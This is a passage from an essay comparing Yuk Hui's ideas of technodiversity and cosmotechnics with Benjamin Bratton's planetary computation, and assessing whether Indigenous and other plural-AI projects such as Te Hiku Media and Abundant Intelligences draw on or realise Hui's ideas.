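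The climate argument is strong. Communities that have watched their local weather for centuries know much that a model leaves out, but they could not have learned from one place what was happening to the whole atmosphere. Hui's concern about the ecological crisis depends on the same planetary science.

The comparison with the New World is weaker. Its animals were new to Europeans, but the people who lived among them already had names for them and ideas about them. Anyone who holds that evidence must update "the category" has to specify whose category, which is where Hui would want to begin. Categories can also be revised too readily, because if every impressive machine is a reason to change the definition of thinking, no machine could ever fail to meet it.

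Bratton says that people have turned computation into a giant slot machine, and that the existing system is not the one they need. He does not expect a single world system, and writes of "hemispherical stacks", rival blocs that enclose their own chips, clouds and apps. Hui would not count these blocs as technodiversity if they are racing to build better versions of the same thing.

### Hui's planetary thinking

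Hui's 2020 essay also considers computation on a planetary scale, but he is less interested in what it reveals than in what it sets in motion. He describes planetarisation as the "total mobilization of matter and energy" and gives the example of a food courier who risks a traffic accident to avoid a penalty from the delivery platform's algorithm. Hui also argues that infrastructure contains assumptions about value, knowledge and existence that its users may not notice. He compares the modern position to looking at the Earth from the Moon and no longer seeing the land under one's feet.

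Hui proposes three kinds of diversity: biodiversity, which depends on locality; noodiversity, which is diversity of thinking; and technodiversity. He argues that the first two depend on technodiversity, because people with only one kind of technology have only one way of dealing with other species and the world.

Hui therefore rejects the "noosphere" of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who expected technology to envelop the globe and merge human thought into a kind of super-brain. Hui sees this as a Western idea of progress presented as universal love. Bratton's "planetary sapience" could be criticised on similar grounds. *Noema*'s introduction to his interview describes it as an "organic and integrated whole" of human and machine intelligences. Bratton does leave open, though, which forms of intelligence would help the planet and which would harm it.

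*Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) develops planetary thinking into a political theory. Hui examines Hegel, who thought that world history led to separate nation-states, and Carl Schmitt, a jurist who joined the Nazi party and imagined a world of a few great regional blocs. Schmitt appeals to Hui because he took technology seriously and wanted more than one centre of power. But Schmitt's blocs still need enemies, whereas Hui wants people and other species to coexist without military and economic competition. Hui thinks this coexistence requires technodiversity, because new borders alone would not end the race for the same technology.

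Like Bratton, Hui does not oppose computers. Heidegger saw cybernetics as the end of Western metaphysics, but Hui thinks it could open new political possibilities. His strongest point against Bratton is that knowledge of the planet does not settle how to live on it. Farmers can use a climate model to estimate how much hotter their region may become, but not to decide whether to treat the land as a stock of resources. Bratton nearly concedes this when he says that the social and philosophical implications of climate models are not computed directly. The point matters for precision farming because the same satellite data could serve several kinds of agriculture, as long as several still exist.

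Hui's claim that biodiversity depends on technodiversity is plausible only if it is about the present, when human techniques determine what happens to many habitats. Taken literally, it is false, because species diversified long before there were tools.

A larger problem with *Machine and Sovereignty* is that Hui explains what planetary thinking must avoid far more clearly than what anyone should do. His main proposal is "epistemological diplomacy", which he hopes scholars and other producers of knowledge will lead instead of national diplomats. He does not work out which institutions would conduct it or why governments would let them. *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, a review in Theory, Culture & Society, likewise asks how planetary thinking is possible while nation-states keep an "iron-grip" on politics.

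Near the end, Hui turns to the French philosopher Henri Bergson and to mysticism as a force that might redirect machines away from speed and efficiency. This may be a way to avoid another universal plan. It also brings him uncomfortably close to Heidegger's remark that only a god can save us, and it gives designers no way to tell whether a new machine has made technology more diverse.

Bratton has a more definite programme than Hui, with a studio and projects, but he can also be vague. A reviewer for the journal boundary 2 found many useful arguments in the 502 pages of *The Stack* but complained of abstractions that never become clear. Bratton has the better argument about how people learn about the planet, while Hui better explains why that knowledge should not lead everyone to the same machines, though he has yet to describe the alternatives.

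### Rivals without a debate

No text in which Bratton discusses or cites Hui has been found. Hui's 2020 essay begins by criticising "enthusiastic authors" who say that planetary computerisation has ended philosophy. Hui does not name them there, and the description fits Bratton badly because Bratton wants to renew philosophy.

The most likely place to find an answer is *Machine Decision Is Not Final* (2025), a volume on China and AI that Bratton edited with Anna Greenspan, Bogna Konior and Amy Ireland. Urbanomic's table of contents lists his afterword, "Apology for Western Theory of AI". Barnes & Noble lists 23 contributors, including Lawrence Lek but not Hui, though a chapter could still discuss Hui. Bratton's programmes at the Strelka Institute, a design school in Moscow, are another possible link, but a guest lecture by Hui there would show only that the two had met.

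Hui and Bratton share publishers and institutions. *Noema* has interviewed both, and Urbanomic published Hui's book on China and Bratton's co-edited volume. Hui has also been a juror for the Berggruen Institute's philosophy prize since 2020, according to e-flux. The two probably know of each other's work, but none of this shows that either influenced the other. They are better understood as rivals over how to think about technology that covers the Earth.

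An extract from *Machine Decision Is Not Final* on Big Think argues against Hui's emphasis on difference without naming him. It treats some worries about technology as universal, because the *Zhuangzi* warned against clever machines much as European intellectuals later did. Zhu and colleagues cite the same warning, but as part of a distinctively Daoist approach to design. Hui could accept that Daoists and Europeans shared the worry, since his claim is about what they would build in response. A working version of the self-erasing tracker would be a small test of that claim.

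## Do Indigenous and other calls for plural AI draw on Hui?

Hui's claim that different cultures could build different machines is hardest to test in AI, where a few companies train the leading systems. Many people want plural AI, which embodies several cultures' languages, values, institutions or ideas of intelligence. The Indigenous researchers and broadcasters who have gone furthest towards building it appear to have reached their position without drawing on Hui.

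### Hui on AI, from the singularity to Kant

In the 2020 interview that the Gwangju Biennale reprinted, Hui opposed the idea of a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. He associates the idea with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and sees it as a Western view of where history must end. He wants technology to develop along different paths instead. Gardels asked what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, since its main products so far seemed to be "CRISPR babies", born from gene-edited embryos, and the surveillance state. Hui replied that a better algorithm for China's social credit system, or better 5G, would still belong to mono-technological culture. He asked whether Chinese thought could produce a new framework for what the West calls scientific progress.

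The reply is consistent with his definition, but it means nothing China now makes in AI is evidence for or against a Chinese cosmotechnics. Hui gave no example of what would be. He admitted that "Daoist robots" sounds exotic and took the joke as an invitation to think.

A year later, Hui turned to the concept of intelligence itself. *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence* (Hui, 2021) links noodiversity with technodiversity, so that different ways of thinking could lead to different machines. Hui draws on Mou Zongsan, a Chinese philosopher who reinterpreted Kant's "intellectual intuition", a direct knowledge of things as they are in themselves. Kant denied that humans have this intuition, but Mou found it affirmed in Chinese thought. If Mou is right, engineers who equate intelligence with calculation have already chosen one tradition over another. But no one can calculate such an intuition,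 so it marks a limit of AI and gives engineers little help in designing a different kind.

In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) is more sympathetic to the technology than many of its critics. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers notes in Chinese by following English instructions, without understanding a word. Hui objects that Searle pictures the computer as an eighteenth-century mechanism, in which each step causes the next. Today's machines are recursive, meaning they feed results back into their own operation and improve. Hui still calls the singularity a myth. He wants people to develop AI as a prosthesis that extends what its users can do, rather than treat it as an imitation human. He also wants them to fit it to "diverse human realities" so that it maintains all three of his diversities, but he does not explain how.

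In *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026) asks whether machines can be intelligent or moral, and whether an algorithm could bring perpetual peace. He proposes a "Kant test" of whether a machine can give itself moral laws, rather than whether it can pass for a human in conversation, as in Turing's test. He concludes that current systems would fail. Roome's *Book Review* (2026) praises the book's account of the limits of computation but objects that Hui's moral reasoning happens almost entirely inside one mind, whereas people form their judgement slowly and among others.

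In July 2026 Hui told the Dutch *Filosofie Magazine* that people debating alignment, the effort to make AI follow human norms, are asking the wrong question. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) gives two reasons: norms differ between cultures and even within one country, and a machine always follows rules that someone else imposed on it. These reasons are in tension, because the first supports plurality while the second applies a single Kantian standard to every culture. A Daoist robot would fail that standard just as an American chatbot would. If no machine can judge morally, the moral side of cosmotechnics has to lie in how people make and use machines.

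*Kant Machine* does not use the word "technodiversity", but Hui is still working on the idea, with 1.5 million euros from the Dutch Research Council for a project called "Technodiversity: A New Lens on AI". According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Professor Yuk Hui Awarded NWO Vici Grant*, he will study the history of ideas behind AI, the economics of automation and how several cultures approach technology. The project is meant to produce a philosophical and political framework, and the announcement does not mention a working system.

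### Indigenous AI from its own documents

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) came out of two workshops and twenty months of discussion among people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. The group's members think Western rationalism alone is too narrow to deal with AI. They look to protocol, meaning a community's guidelines for starting and keeping up relationships, including those with animals, rocks and wind. The group thinks developers building a product are also building a relationship, which they have to look after.

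This resembles cosmotechnics because it joins a view of what exists to rules of conduct and applies both to machines. But the group traces it to other sources, including a paper on Aboriginal knowledge and robotics by Angie Abdilla and a co-author and a 2018 essay, "Making Kin with the Machines". Its reading list includes Bratton's *The Stack* and Descola but not Hui, so the work seems to have developed in parallel with his. Hui's wish for AI to be a prosthesis also conflicts with the group's fear that people who see AI only as useful will come to treat it as a slave.

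The group is more careful than Hui about who may speak for a culture. Its members write that no single Indigenous perspective exists and that they do not represent even their own communities. One member, the Hawaiian researcher ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, prefers to define "Indigenous AI" as AI in dialogue with a community, because the community then decides what counts. He thinks defining it as AI by Indigenous people misses the point, since any new neural-network component he invented would qualify. Defining it as AI for Indigenous people would let any company sell an app under that name. His preferred definition avoids much of the essentialism that critics find in Hui, since a community can debate and change its decision, but it does not specify how the machine should work.

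*Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) goes further into engineering. It describes a research programme directed by Jason Edward Lewis of Concordia University in Montreal, who edited the position paper, and Hēmi Whaanga of Massey University in New Zealand. The programme has a government grant of more than $22 million over six years, according to *Indigenous-Led AI*, published by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC).

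Lewis and colleagues criticise a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals in many environments. This definition makes intelligence a property of one agent, whereas Lewis and colleagues think it arises from relations among people, other beings and places. They also point out that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 newspaper statement that ranked racial groups by average IQ. A definition can be sound despite an ugly origin, so the argument from relations is stronger.

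Local teams called Pods do the work. The Hawaiian Pod is designing software to help people decide how to manage soil. Lewis and colleagues say farming AI usually aims at productivity, whereas the Pod wants to combine soil science with Hawaiian knowledge of a landscape's history and support a reciprocal relationship between people and soil. That would be an alternative to the precision farming that worries Zhang and Cantrell.

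Abundant Intelligences plans to concentrate on its technical work in its fifth and sixth years, and much of the engineering remains to be done. The researchers first have to put knowledge held in stories, songs and land practices into a form that machines can read, which they admit may not be possible. Even if they succeed, the result could be one more dataset for the usual methods. Their references do not include Hui, so this is also parallel work, although the idea that a different conception of intelligence should lead to a different kind of AI is very close to his.

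Te Hiku Media already has a working speech-recognition model for te reo Māori, the Māori language. According to RNZ, the charitable media and technology organisation belongs to five iwi, or tribes, in New Zealand's far north. To train the model, Te Hiku asked the public for recordings. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post by the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 92 per cent for te reo and 82 per cent for bilingual speech.

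The project's rules of ownership set it apart. Te Hiku named its licence after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and may use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, complained in Scoop (2024) that global technology companies accept lower standards of Māori pronunciation and involve no proficient speakers in making their tools. Te Hiku is now building a platform, Papa Reo, with which smaller Indigenous communities could make their own speech tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Its seven years of state funding began in 2020 and should end around 2027.

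Te Hiku's technology is more familiar. It uses NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, and Caleb Moses, a data scientist who worked on the project, told the working group in 2019 that he followed what Google, Facebook and other large laboratories were doing and adapted it to his own scale. He dreamed of an Indigenous laboratory whose image-recognition and chess programs would be as advanced as anyone's. Hui would see this as joining the race. People trying to revive a language may reasonably prefer a tool that works now to a new theory of progress. There is no known link between Te Hiku and Hui, and Te Hiku's interest in language revival and control of data is enough to explain the project.

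### Direct uptake in Brazil and Berlin

*Technodiversity and the global majority*, a white paper that the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) wrote around the end of 2023, takes its main terms and much of its argument from Hui. It also cites an unpublished manuscript of his on democracy, which suggests that the institute and Hui were in contact.

ITS Rio applies these ideas to the European Union's AI Act and a similar Brazilian bill, both of which regulate AI according to its risks. It wants legislators to consider technodiversity too, so that they do more than limit the harm from one kind of AI. Its medical example uses the term more loosely than Hui does, because doctors could apply the same AI in different ways in Chinese and Western medicine. A better example, from Hui's manuscript, is a social network based on groups instead of individuals, which would need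 a different design from the start. The paper ends by calling for an alliance, but it doesn't draft a legal clause or describe a system, so a legislator persuaded by it would still not know what to require.

In *Unlearning the Mineral Mind*, a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, Filinich also uses both of Hui's terms. Filinich asks how non-Western cosmologies might rewrite the logic of machines and looks mainly to art for an answer.

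Hui took part in a symposium on this question, "Intelligence and Technodiversity", at ICI Berlin on 30 June 2026. Its organisers, Franco Costantini and José Antonio Magalhães, wanted to explore how intelligence relates to different cosmologies, a question they thought his new book had left open. Lou Manuel Arsenault spoke on Mesoamerican cosmotechnics, Penny Yiou Peng on Chinese thought and "artificial wisdom", and Karin Valis on personal embeddings, before a conversation between Hui and Magalhães. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place words or images with similar meanings near one another, and the organisers thought they might support non-Western cosmologies. This was the most technical idea in the programme, but learning embeddings from Aztec texts by the usual method would still use the same technique to produce a different arrangement of words.

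In ICI Berlin's announcement, the organisers also say that projects for diverse AI face limits because computing power is concentrated and training data are unequally available. Moses had described much the same problem, recalling that Google could run object recognition on all of Street View in about two days. A newer Māori voice model depends on computing power that a Wellington company donated to run it for a year. Keegan, the university researcher responsible for the model, is discussing its guardianship with three iwi instead of releasing it publicly.

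This is awkward for Hui, who expects new technology to start from new thinking. A community with its own idea of intelligence but no computers will probably end up adapting someone else's model. But the organisers ask whether AI has to be so centralised, since intelligence can also emerge from many interacting agents. Small communities would have more room to experiment if AI could be less centralised.

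### Four meanings of plural AI

Koch, Bella and colleagues (2024) explain in *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* why adding languages to the training data, the simplest way to make AI more plural, is not enough. Developers of early digital dictionaries arranged English words in a tree of meanings and attached other languages to it, which left gaps wherever another language divided up meanings differently. The family tree that a programmer proposed at the W3C workshop had the same fault. Machine learning no longer needs such trees, but Koch and colleagues think it reduces language to average meanings, in which case a model could handle many languages and still represent them all in the same way.

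Adjustable cultural values would let users choose, for example, Confucian or Catholic answers. Hui's remark that norms differ within a country is a good argument against having one setting per nation. Even finer settings would change the answers but not how the system learns, as with the iPhone in Hui's anecdote. Training a model on different values does alter its internal numbers, but if that were enough to make it a different technology, every software update would be a new technology too.

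Local ownership changes who may use a system and who benefits. ITS Rio argues that this is not enough, because the assumptions about knowledge built into a technology matter more than who owns it. Te Hiku is hard to classify because it may fit only one of Hui's two terms, technodiversity and cosmotechnics. Its speech model does not show technodiversity if it works like other speech models. But cosmotechnics joins a moral order to technical activities, and Te Hiku does this by collecting people's voices under a rule of guardianship grounded in a Māori moral order. By that definition, Te Hiku fits the term better than most of the art that curators have shown under it.

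A different idea of intelligence comes closest to technodiversity because it could change what engineers try to build. But a team can also describe intelligence as relational and still train an ordinary model.

Having several national suppliers meets none of these aims by itself. Chinese models that anyone can download help with local ownership, because a community can run and modify them on its own computers. But if their makers are competing with American companies to build a better version of the same thing, Hui's answer to Gardels about 5G applies to them too.

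### Has anyone specified a different system?

To meet Hui's standard, an AI system would have to differ in an identifiable technical feature, such as the goal it learns to pursue or how it represents the world. That difference would also have to come from a different way of knowing.

Lewis and colleagues propose software agents that pursue goals based on consensus and learn by observing one another. This could become a distinct design, but their paper contains no algorithm for it. LiveLanguage, the multilingual database that Koch and colleagues discuss, is further along, because its developers have begun to rebuild its data models to depend less on English. Its different design does not come from a different cosmology, however. Koch and colleagues say the motives were an appreciation of cultural diversity and dissatisfaction with AI translation, and they place the project within a Western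 discussion of social change.

JSwarm, a language for directing swarms of machines, has a clearer non-Western source. Abbass and two co-authors, who published it in 2022, were inspired by Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language. Yet Lewis and colleagues cite the JSwarm paper as an example of research that extracts traditional knowledge at a community's expense. JSwarm may be a small success if technodiversity is only about design, but if it includes the moral order in Hui's definition of cosmotechnics, designers also need a proper relationship with the people whose knowledge they use. Te Hiku has that relationship but uses familiar technology, and none of these projects has yet published a specification for an AI system that combines such a relationship with a different kind of technology.
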